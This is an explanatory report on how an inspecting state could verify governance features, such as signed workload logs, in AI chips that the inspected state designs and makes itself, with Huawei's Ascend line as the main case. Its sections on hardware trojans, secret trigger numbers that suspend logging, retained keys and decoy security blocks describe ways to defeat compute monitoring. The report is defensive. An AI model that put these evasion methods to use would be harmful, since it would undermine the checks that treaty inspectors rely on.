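# Verifying governance features in AI chips that the inspected state designs and makes itself

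## Why a chip made by the inspected state is hard to check

AI chips are processors built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable models use thousands of them for months at a time, and the chips are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped and housed. Several research groups have therefore proposed that an international agreement on AI could work partly through the chips. Each party's chips would carry governance features, which are built-in functions that report, prove or limit how the owner uses the chip. A rival state, or a body acting for it, would want evidence that the features are present and work as claimed. That rival is the inspecting state, and the state whose chips it checks is the inspected state.

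Verifying a chip's governance features is simplest when a firm from the inspecting state designed the chip. It is much harder when the inspected state designs and makes its own chips, as China does with Huawei's Ascend line, because everyone who could vouch for the chip answers to the government under inspection.

Suppose a treaty caps the size of AI training runs and requires every chip to sign a log of its workloads. Each chip has a security block, the small part that implements the governance features and holds the secret keys. Whenever the chip runs a program, the block records which code and data it used and how many operations it performed, then signs the record with its key. An inspector with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the record since, but cannot confirm from the signature that the record was true or complete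 when the block signed it.

A state that makes its own chips could cheat in several ways and still send inspectors only valid signatures. Its designers could add a circuit that suspends logging whenever a particular number appears in the input, or leave a second route to the arithmetic units that bypasses the security block. Its factory could keep a copy of every key, so that an ordinary computer could sign logs for work the chips never did. The state could also make another batch of chips with no security block and run them in a building the inspectors don't know about.

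### The features, and the law so far

Signed logs are one of several candidates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the others.

- Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running.
- Workload logging gives outsiders a trustworthy account of the computing, code or data that went into a model, ideally without exposing the model.
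- Usage limits make a chip refuse some work, for example by capping how many chips can join at high bandwidth or by stopping when a licence expires.
- Location reports give evidence of roughly where a chip is.

Most designs for these features start from parts that already exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, describes workload logging built on secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. The chip's vendor normally approves that software. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that Nvidia, Huawei and others have introduced or announced related security functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the signing key in a separate processor, sealed with the AI chip in an enclosure that erases the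 key if anyone tampers with the enclosure. That makes the critical part smaller, but somebody still has to manufacture it, and Petrie and colleagues accept that all parties would have to be satisfied with the monitoring of its supply chain.

As of early December 2026, no known international agreement in force requires any of these features. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts by supposing that the United States, China and others might seek one. The closest thing to a legal requirement is a domestic US bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require some means of checking where exported AI chips end up. In mid-November it was still one of three bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip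 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), periodic on-site audits could replace any feature in silicon. The bill targets smuggling to China and would not cover the chips that China makes for itself. Feasibility is disputed even for American designs. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them.

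### From source design to package

A modern chip passes through several forms before it reaches a data centre, and fraud is possible at each one. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, describes the sequence.

Engineers start from a specification and write the source design in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The source design reads somewhat like program code and describes how data moves through the circuit. Engineers usually buy some blocks from other firms and merge them in. Synthesis software then converts the source design into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them, using a library of standard cells (ready-made layouts of single gates) that suits the chosen factory. Other software places the cells and routes the wires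 to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip.

The factory, or a specialist mask shop, uses the layout to make masks, which are patterned plates that each print one layer onto a wafer, the silicon disc that carries many chips. Once the layers are complete, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, and a packaging plant connects each die to its outside contacts and encloses it. The chips are also tested and loaded with secret data, including keys. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the loading stage provisioning.

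A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to the design or the silicon that defeats or bypasses the chip's stated function. Sisejkovic and colleagues include removing circuitry as well as adding it. A trojan typically has a trigger, which responds to an event such as a rare input, a count of clock cycles or a radio signal, and a payload, which does the damage. In the treaty example, the payload might only stop a counter.

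| Stage | What a dishonest party could change |
|---|---|
| Source design | Write in a trojan, weaken the random numbers behind the keys, or merge in a bought block that contains a trojan |
| Netlist | Use synthesis software that adds gates absent from the source design, or hide a trojan inside a standard cell |
| Layout | Add or rewire cells, or insert a ready-drawn block with a trojan in it |
| Masks | Swap a mask or add one, so that the wafer departs from the disclosed layout |
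| Wafer and die | Alter the doping of existing transistors, the added impurities that govern how they conduct, while leaving the wiring as drawn |
| Package | Add a second circuit or an antenna that can receive a trigger |
| Testing and provisioning | Pass altered chips as sound, or keep copies of the keys |
| Deployment | Exchange examined chips for altered ones |

Rekhi and colleagues hold that a trojan can be inserted only before packaging, whereas Sisejkovic and colleagues allow for hostile additions at assembly. The disagreement is mostly about scope. NIST's analysis concerns circuits inside the silicon, which packaging cannot alter, but an inspector has to consider anything inside the finished enclosure. In a US patent, *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021) propose to catch swapped or added masks by comparing measurements from the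 production line with the design files.

In 2023 Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware trojan outside the laboratory, only allegations, such as the speculation that one had blinded a Syrian radar before an air strike. But researchers have built working trojans in silicon, and a company that found one in its products would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence on whether the danger is real.

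The stage at which a change is made determines which checks can reveal it. Swapping a mask leaves the source design, netlist and layout unchanged, so comparing the silicon with the layout could expose the swap. A trojan in the source design carries through to every later form of the design, so the finished chip matches its layout and the same comparison would miss the trojan.

### Ordinary chip security trusts somebody

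Most research on trojans grew out of a commercial worry. A company that designs a chip but owns no factory must send its layout to a manufacturer abroad. Because the company trusts itself, it can supply a golden reference, which is a layout or chip known to be free of trojans, to compare the others against. Sisejkovic and colleagues explicitly treat the design's owner as trusted and set aside the case of a client who gives a specification to an untrusted owner. An inspecting state is in a position close to that client's.

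Their scoring scheme shows how much depends on the assumption. They rate the effort of inserting a tailored trojan as *E = κ/τ* and its potential impact as *I = τ·δ*. Here *κ* is the work of understanding the target, from 1 for a source design to 5 for a finished device; *τ* is 1 in a trusted setting and 2 in an untrusted one; and *δ* is 1 without direct access to the design and 2 with it. A rogue employee who alters the source design inside a trusted company scores an effort of 1 and an impact of 2. If the company itself is the adversary, *τ* becomes 2 and the same act scores 0.5 and 4, the lowest effort and highest impact the scheme allows. A factory that alters the layout scores 1.5 and 4. These scores are rough judgements, and they probably make the defence look stronger than it is, since an owner who wrote the design has nothing to reverse-engineer.

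Familiar protections fail here because they rely on trusting the chip's designer, which in this case is the inspected state. Logic locking adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, which keeps a factory from learning what it is making. Rekhi and colleagues consider such techniques powerful against an untrusted manufacturer, but here the inspected state would hold the key. Commercial attestation also depends on trusting the maker. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) deals with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, and lists as its first assumption that the chip follows its maker's claims. Users have to trust those claims because the commercial designs are closed.

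The NIST analysis by Rekhi and colleagues rates the threat of trojan insertion from 0 to 10, depending on who colludes. The rating is 10 when the designer, the integrator who merges the bought-in blocks, and the manufacturer all work together. It drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because someone who knows the circuit can choose an extremely rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect. The ratings rank threats by severity but don't measure how far apart they are. They are meant to help a defender decide which stages to secure, and Rekhi and colleagues single out testing as critical. When the inspected state designs and makes the chip itself, the inspecting state faces a threat rated 10, and the testers also work for the inspected state.

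The data centre's operator is on the same side as the chip's maker, so it can send the trigger to the chip deliberately, whereas a commercial saboteur has to hope that the trigger somehow gets there. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit number, a tester who tried a billion values a second for a year would cover about one part in 10²² of the possibilities.

Baker and colleagues write that designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users "may all collude" in a government-led effort, and the research problems this creates had received little or no work by early 2025. One problem is how to check a chip's firmware, its lowest level of software. The check compares a fingerprint of the firmware with a reference value. Inspectors cannot rely on an untrusted designer to supply that value, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides generate it together. Another problem is that a designer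 could publish false performance figures, and inspectors who relied on them would miscount the chip's work.

Collusion on this scale is difficult and risky for the cheating state. Sisejkovic and colleagues say that a coordinated attack takes much planning and investment, though they also think it may be more likely than an attack by a lone saboteur. More participants also mean more possible whistleblowers. Cankaya adds that a state that wants to remain a respected party to the agreement must avoid being caught even once, so a modest chance of detection can deter it if the penalty is heavy enough. A treaty can also give inspectors access that no commercial customer could get, including access to the factory. Cankaya still refuses to trust any digital chip made outside the relying state, inspected or not, and prefers monitoring devices outside the AI chip.

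### What the inspecting state must establish

A signed log counts as evidence only if four claims hold: the design is honest, the silicon matches the design, every deployed chip matches the ones that inspectors examined, and the inspected state makes no comparable chips in secret. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest component, because a rational cheater will exploit that component. The same reasoning applies to these four claims, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Each claim also requires a different kind of evidence. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures from design through manufacturing and finds none sufficient alone.

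Inspectors have to check the design for deliberate flaws that look like accidents as well as for obvious trojans. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. Publishing a design is therefore weak evidence that it has no such flaws. Inspectors must also look beyond the security block, since Baker and colleagues warn that a well-designed one might be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip.

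To check that a chip matches its design, inspectors have to work backward through the production sequence, from the physical layers to the layout, then to the netlist and source design. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against its source design as an open research problem.

The most thorough examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample, and the claim about deployed chips is partly statistical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors examine a small number of finished chips chosen at random. How many compromised chips they can safely miss depends on the violation. Aarne and Petrie reason that a forbidden training run would require many compromised chips, while smuggling a powerful model out of the monitored system might require only one.

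If the state could make chips unseen, the other three claims would be irrelevant, because it could move the forbidden work to chips without governance features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and that regulation combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. But a state with a lawful chip industry can more easily run extra wafers through a factory the inspectors already know about. The paper therefore proposes putting inspectors and cameras in declared factories, interviewing employees and auditing inventory.

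## China's AI chip industry and what inspectors would have to cover

The size of an inspection depends on how many chip designs China has, how many chips it makes and how small the features on them are. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, now plans a new generation of its Ascend AI chips every year, and at least nine other Chinese firms design AI chips.

### Huawei's chips and the factories behind them

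Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that share a compute die. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has slower memory and is suited to processing prompts. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory and is suited to generating answers. In a 2026 analysis, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

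Huawei announced the next generation at the Huawei Connect conference on 17 September 2026. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The table combines the release years with Epoch AI's account of the silicon.

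| Chip | Release | Compute silicon | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | Two dies of about 665 mm² | 7 nm class, with many dies from TSMC in Taiwan |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | Two dies of about 400 mm² | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | Larger dies, more dies, or both | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | Larger dies, more dies, or both | Probably SMIC N+4 |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | Dies stacked on top of each other | 5–7 nm class |

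SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker, and N+3 is its most advanced process in mass production. US export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and in 2025 Huawei said it would use the processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland". N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. At N+3's density, the two compute dies of an Ascend 950 could hold some 90 billion transistors.

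Analysts disagree about whether N+3 suits chips of this size. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that it does not, because the process is new and a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. Epoch AI also sees a yield problem but thinks Huawei responded by shrinking the dies from 665 to 400 square millimetres. A published teardown of an Ascend 950 could show which process Huawei used, but not how many dies SMIC discarded.

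Labels such as "7 nm" name a class of process and don't measure any part of the chip. The metal pitch, the distance from one edge of a wire to the same edge of the next, is a better guide to the imaging resolution inspectors would need. Tom's Hardware reported that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, and measured a smallest pitch of 32.5 nanometres. The wires are therefore roughly 16 nanometres wide, far too small for an optical microscope to resolve. Inspectors would need electron or X-ray imaging, and would have to decide how much of each die to cover at that resolution. An AI chip doesn't have to use the tightest pitch everywhere, but inspectors would have to be equipped for it.

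If Huawei keeps to its plans, inspections will get harder because its stacked chips will split some circuits between two bonded dies. Inspectors will have to separate or image both dies and work out the connections between them. Huawei calls the technique LogicFolding and is trying it in phone chips first, starting in 2026.

Inspectors might also have to examine chips other than the Ascend processors. AsiaOne reports that Huawei has developed eleven chips around UnifiedBus, its technology for linking processors into large systems. If an agreement capped how many AI chips could work together at high speed, a linking chip with a hidden bypass could defeat the cap even if every processor complied.

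### Output, and the memory shortage that limits it

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure consists of about 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations, but Epoch AI describes the split between models as uncertain.

To compare chips of different strength, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, mostly by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 each. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 5.9 million chips, which equal 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.9 each. On paper, Huawei needs between six and seven chips to match the computing power of one average Nvidia chip. An inspector checking a given amount of computing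 power would therefore have six to seven times as many chips to count if they were Huawei's, although each one missed would matter less.

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies and sits beside the compute dies. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and XMC, can provide enough for only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

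The memory shortage gives inspectors a second way to count chips. Each 950DT needs four memory stacks, so an audit of CXMT and XMC would put a ceiling on how many Huawei could have finished from domestic supplies. This would work less well for the 950PR, half of this year's estimated output, because it probably uses a more ordinary kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The audit would also miss smuggled stacks. Epoch AI allows for enough of them to make 80,000 chips in 2026, but calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

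The ceiling on chip output will also rise as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese-made memory stacks. A rough and deliberately optimistic calculation gives 12 to 18 million in 2030, so a sampling plan that suits 2026 output could be far too small by then.

Inspectors may have to examine the memory as well as the processor. Huawei plans to present a custom high-bandwidth memory at a conference in February 2027, with built-in controllers that manage the traffic between memory and processor (Faisal, 2026, *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*). If Huawei uses this design in an Ascend chip, inspectors could no longer treat the memory as passive storage, because its controllers could also hide a trojan.

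Where the chips go matters as much as how many there are. Huawei told its September conference that it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many AI chips, to more than 370 customers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. Huawei did not say how many chips each one holds, but its best-known 910C system has 384. If all the supernodes were that size, hundreds of owners would hold about 384,000 chips between them. By contrast, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to put at least 160,000 950DT chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, equal to half of Epoch AI's estimate for that chip's 2026 production. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is also exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, where inspectors would need another government's consent.

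Huawei accounts for only about half of Chinese production. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Adding Huawei's estimated 2026 output brings the two-year total above 3 million, excluding other firms' 2026 output. Inspectors would have to sample from a population of that size. These chips also predate any agreement, so negotiators would have to decide whether to retrofit them, retire them or monitor them some other way.

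### The other designers, and China's own security evaluation

The best public list of the other designers comes from the Chinese government. On 26 May 2026 two state evaluation centres, one for information security and one for the protection of state secrets, published their first list of "secure and reliable" AI chips. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports that nine chips from seven makers passed.

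| Designer | Chips on the May 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

An agreement that covered only the firms on this list would miss important producers. Cambricon, which aims to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026, was absent, as were Enflame and Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin. Companies choose whether to submit their products, so a firm's absence doesn't mean that its chips failed. A later list in 2026 added Kunlunxin's M100 and the Ascend 950.

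The evaluation mainly determines what the Chinese state may buy. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* describes it as an increasingly important reference for government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. All nine chips received Level I, the lowest grade, valid for three years. The Ascend 950 later received Level II.

Public accounts of what the evaluators test are thin. Tom's Hardware says only that each chip in May had to pass tests under a set of requirements called Anke V3.0. The fullest description concerns a later version of the rules and the highest grade, Level III, which no AI chip has yet received. 陶 (2026), in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site IT168, lists the criteria for that grade:

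- completion of the key steps of design, development and production within China
- compliance with intellectual property rules
- continuity of supply
- disclosure of known risks
- maintenance after sale

Most of these criteria concern China's independence from foreign suppliers. The closest to a check for trojans is disclosure of known risks, but a maker that had planted a trojan would be unlikely to disclose it. None of the criteria involves comparing finished chips with their designs. Even if the examination were thorough, the inspecting state would have to rely on the inspected state's own agencies. The preference for domestic production also makes outside inspection harder, because each foreign supplier that drops out leaves one fewer independent source of information about how the chip was made.

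The list could still be a starting point for a declaration of chip models if the parties tied each entry to particular silicon. "Ascend 910", for instance, is a family that includes the 910B and 910C.

Design reviewers would have to cover at least ten firms, including the three absentees. Each firm has its own source designs, and several have more than one current product. If every firm had to use the same security block, inspectors could review one block instead of ten, but they would still have to check how each designer connected it to the rest of the chip. Manufacturing is more concentrated. Tom's Hardware reports that all the certified chipmakers compete for production slots at SMIC.

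### What outsiders have learned by taking the chips apart

Outside laboratories have already established where some of these chips came from. In October 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips for paying clients, announced the results of teardowns of several Ascend 910C samples. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), it concluded that TSMC had made the compute dies, and it found an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. The samples also contained parts from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, in breach of US export controls.

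According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent or more advanced product. So TSMC accepted that it had made the die, and disputed only what the finding implied about its current sales.

A manufacturing process leaves physical traces that a chip's owner cannot easily remove, such as the spacing of transistors and the structure of the metal layers. Huawei had not disclosed which process was used to make the Kirin 9030, but *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, December 2025) identified it from structural and dimensional measurements. SemiAnalysis later studied the same chip in its own laboratory. An inspecting state could use such measurements to test a declaration that a particular factory made a particular chip.

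The 910C results apply to the samples, not to every chip sold under that name. Epoch AI says many 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC, so SMIC may have made others. TSMC and SMIC cannot print exactly the same layout, because each has its own design rules and standard cells. If both made 910C dies, inspectors would need a separate reference for each version and a sample large enough to include both.

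Knowing who made a die does not rule out a trojan, since even a reputable factory would print one that was already in the customer's layout. Inspectors can identify the manufacturing process by measuring small areas of the die, but to find a few altered gates they might need images of the whole circuit and a trustworthy layout to compare them with. The published findings cover the chip's components and origin, and are not evidence for or against hidden functions.

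TSMC received the layout of the Huawei dies it made, and if it kept the files, it could give inspectors a copy that Huawei had no chance to alter afterwards. That copy would help to show that the silicon matched the submitted layout, but not that the layout was free of hidden functions. There is no equivalent source outside China for dies made by SMIC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust its foreign stockpile this year.

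Foreign laboratories may not always be able to get samples of Chinese AI chips. China placed TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. The firm still published its Kirin analysis two months later, but that processor came in a phone on general sale. AI chips go to a few hundred known customers, and an inspected state could control which chips reached a foreign laboratory. An agreement would therefore have to give inspectors the right to choose and remove chips themselves.

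## Reviewing the disclosed design

The right to remove chips helps inspectors only if they know what the chips should contain. The inspected state would therefore have to disclose its design, and reviewers would have to search it for hidden functions before anyone used it as a reference. Baker and colleagues divide this work into four steps: disclose the design, confirm that it is authentic, test it for vulnerabilities, and deal with any flaws found. Nobody can patch a finished circuit, so the remedies for hardware flaws are to revoke the affected keys, stop using the chips, or fall back on verification methods outside the chip. It would be cheaper to review the design before the factory makes its masks.

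### What the inspected state would disclose

Reviewers would need more than the source design of the security block. A workable disclosure would include:

- a written specification of what each governance feature must do and must never do
- the source design of the security block and of every circuit that connects to it
- the netlist, the standard cells and the final layout
- the firmware, including the permanent start-up code
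- the scripts, settings and version numbers of the design software

A reviewer can call something a hidden function only if the specification states the chip's functions exactly. Ordinary chip specifications are not exact enough for this. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, which came out of a 2013 workshop of American chip and software specialists, notes that they can run to thousands of pages of ordinary prose and still be ambiguous. High-level models are often deliberately vague about security to leave engineers free to make design choices later. Under a treaty, a requirement to "log all work" would have to specify whether copying data counts as work and whether the log runs in the factory's test mode. Otherwise a designer could defend almost any gap in the log as permitted behaviour.

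The start-up code needs the same scrutiny as the circuits. Makers often burn it into the chip during manufacture, and Baker and colleagues point out that a flaw can then be impossible to repair. They also warn that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware could report a clean measurement.

Both sides would compute a cryptographic hash of the files on the day of disclosure. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, so neither side could later substitute a different version unnoticed. Disclosing this much without giving away trade secrets is a separate problem.

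### Searching for functions that nobody specified

Chip companies already put a great deal of effort into checking designs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60 to 70 per cent of a chip's development cost and schedule. In a 2024 industry survey, the average project had about 14 verification engineers at its peak, compared with about 12 design engineers.

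Nearly all of that work has a different purpose from a treaty review. CCC and SRC describe it as checking whether the chip does what it was designed to do, not whether it does anything else. To test a workload log, for example, an engineer simulates a thousand programs and confirms that the log records each one correctly. A design with a trojan that activates only on one particular number would pass every test. Even an honest and very large test record from the inspected state would therefore be weak evidence that the design has no trojan.

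Reviewers can start with the parts of the design that ordinary tests never exercise. They simulate many workloads, list the lines of the source design that never run and the signals that never change, and check those by hand. This method catches crude trojans, but a careful designer would evade it by building the trigger from signals that all change in everyday use and making only their combination rare. Zheng and colleagues add that no single measure of test coverage can show that verification is complete.

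Reviewers can also work backwards from a signal that matters, such as the one that switches logging on, by having software list every signal that can influence it. If a data input appears on the list, someone has to explain why. The list should be short for a well-designed security block, but in a large chip it can grow to thousands of entries, most of them harmless. Reviewers then need a way to dismiss the harmless ones without trusting the designer's explanation.

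### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design has a stated property for every possible input. A very small logging circuit illustrates the method.

Let *L* be a one-bit register that holds 1 while the log is running. Let *B* be a signal that becomes 1 when start-up finishes, and let *X* be a 128-bit number arriving from outside. In an honest design, the value of *L* at the next tick of the clock is:

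*L(t+1) = L(t) OR B(t)*

The property to prove is that no input can switch off the log. If *L(t)* is 1, then *L(t+1)* must be 1, whatever *B* and *X* are. The proof takes one line, since "1 OR anything" equals 1. Because it applies at every tick, a log that is on stays on until someone resets the chip.

A dishonest designer adds a secret number *K*:

*L(t+1) = (L(t) OR B(t)) AND NOT (X(t) = K)*

A formal tool searches for values that break the property, meaning that *L(t)* is 1 and *L(t+1)* is 0. It immediately finds *X = K*, because it treats the comparison with *K* as 128 small equations, one for each bit, and solves them instead of guessing values as a tester would. The tool therefore easily finds a trigger that is hopeless to find by testing, and it also reveals the secret number.

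Checking is harder when the trigger depends on earlier inputs. Suppose the trojan sets a hidden register when one number arrives and stops the log when a second number follows. The tool will still report that the log can stop if the hidden register holds 1. But designs without a trojan also produce such reports, because the tool considers combinations of register values that can never occur. An engineer has to prove that each suspicious combination is unreachable, and much of the work in formal verification goes into these proofs.

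One property is not enough either. The log could stay on and record the wrong amounts. Reviewers would need a set of properties along these lines:

| Property to prove | Cheating it would rule out |
|---|---|
| No input stops the log before the next reset | A secret number that suspends logging |
| The arithmetic units do nothing while the log is off | Unrecorded work just after a reset |
| Each operation raises the count by the right amount | A trojan that skips some operations |
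| The count never returns to a lower value | A counter that overflows and starts again from zero |
| The signing key influences no output except signatures | A leak of the key through another contact |

Trying to prove the fourth property could expose a flaw that a reviewer could easily miss when reading the source design. A 64-bit counter can hold numbers up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would fill it in about five hours, and the count would then restart at zero, so the proof would fail.

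The last property in the table, that secret data never reaches a public output, is what CCC and SRC call a generic security property. Reviewers can prove it without specifying everything else the chip does, so they could begin such proofs while the parties were still arguing over the full specification.

A proof applies only to the circuit model given to the verification tool. A source design describes the circuit in ones and zeros, so a proof about it cannot rule out a trojan that relies on stored electric charge or altered transistors. A proof also holds only under its assumptions. Engineers routinely assume that the chip's test mode is off, so the proof does not cover what the chip does if an operator turns that mode on.

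### How large a design reviewers can prove things about

A circuit with *n* bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ possible states. At 300 bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even a small processor has many thousands of bits. Formal tools avoid listing every state, but they can still run out of time or memory. In their October 2026 survey, Zheng and colleagues still count this "state-space explosion" among the main limits of formal methods.

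The difficulty of a proof depends on the property as much as on the design, so no single number marks the limit. The proof about *L* involves three signals, and it would be just as short in a chip with 90 billion transistors, provided nothing else fed into *L*. Proving that every operation on the chip reaches the log would involve most of the control circuitry.

CCC and SRC reported in 2013 that engineers were using formal methods to show that a circuit for adding floating-point numbers met the international standard, or that certain components could not block each other forever. Processors that reorder their instructions to save time are much harder to verify, because a proof must cover every order in which the instructions might finish. Researchers had verified a model of one such processor by 2002. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*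 (2026) compares several such processors sharing a memory with a much simpler description in which each one runs its instructions in order.

A dedicated security block can be far simpler than that, with one small processor, some encryption circuits and a few counters, so thorough proofs about it look achievable. A complete AI chip is harder, and Zheng and colleagues list scaling to industrial designs as an unsolved challenge for AI-assisted verification. However, much of an AI chip's area consists of copies of the same arithmetic core. A proof about one core would serve for all of them, and reviewers could concentrate on the circuits that connect the cores.

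Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal verification was labour-intensive and that AI might make it cheaper and more widely applicable. Since 2024, researchers have published dozens of studies on AI for hardware verification, according to Zheng and colleagues. Typically, a language model reads the specification and writes properties in a formal language, and a conventional tool then tries to prove them. This arrangement suits a treaty because the conventional tool will reject a false property no matter who wrote it, so neither side has to trust the language model's reasoning.

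The weak point is that a property can be true but useless. A language model might write "if the log is off and an operation finishes, raise an alarm." If a trojan disables the counter while the log still formally counts as on, the tool would prove the property and miss the trojan. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a proof can satisfy the tool without capturing what the designers intended. Someone still has to judge whether the properties together ensure an accurate log.

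Some AI methods would also need changing before reviewers could use them against a dishonest designer. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes a system that responds to a failed proof by revising the source design, the specification and the properties together. This is sensible for engineers who want a working chip, since the mistake might be in any of the three. In a treaty review, however, the failed proof may be the only sign of a trojan, and a system that rewrote the property would remove that sign. The two sides would do better to agree on the properties before the reviewers open the source design, and to record every later change and the reason for it.

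### The decoy problem

Proofs about the security block are worthless if the block is a decoy, even if its design is open. The best-known open projects are OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and Caliptra, a similar design that manufacturers can build into larger processors. Aarne and Petrie consider both promising starting points for an international standard. Anyone can inspect their source designs, but if Huawei built Caliptra into an Ascend chip, the published files would not show whether the chip's arithmetic units could run without it.

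A chip could bypass the security block in many ways. A second management processor could send commands directly to the arithmetic units. The chip could start from another memory that holds unapproved firmware. A power-saving circuit could stop the block's clock, which would freeze the log while the rest of the chip kept working. None of these requires changing the security block, so proofs about the block alone would still hold.

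One systematic check uses the netlist, which lists the chip's circuits and the wires connecting them. Reviewers delete the security block from the netlist and have software search for any remaining path from the chip's outside contacts or memory to the arithmetic units. Any such path is a possible bypass. The search is simple enough to run on netlists that are far too big for general proofs.

The check works best if the security block sits in the path of the commands, so that no operation can start until its command has passed through the block. If the block sits to one side and receives reports from another circuit, deleting it during the check leaves every route intact. Reviewers then have to prove that the other circuit reports each operation correctly. An agreement could make that proof unnecessary by requiring the block to sit in the command path, although passing every command through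 an extra circuit might slow the chip somewhat.

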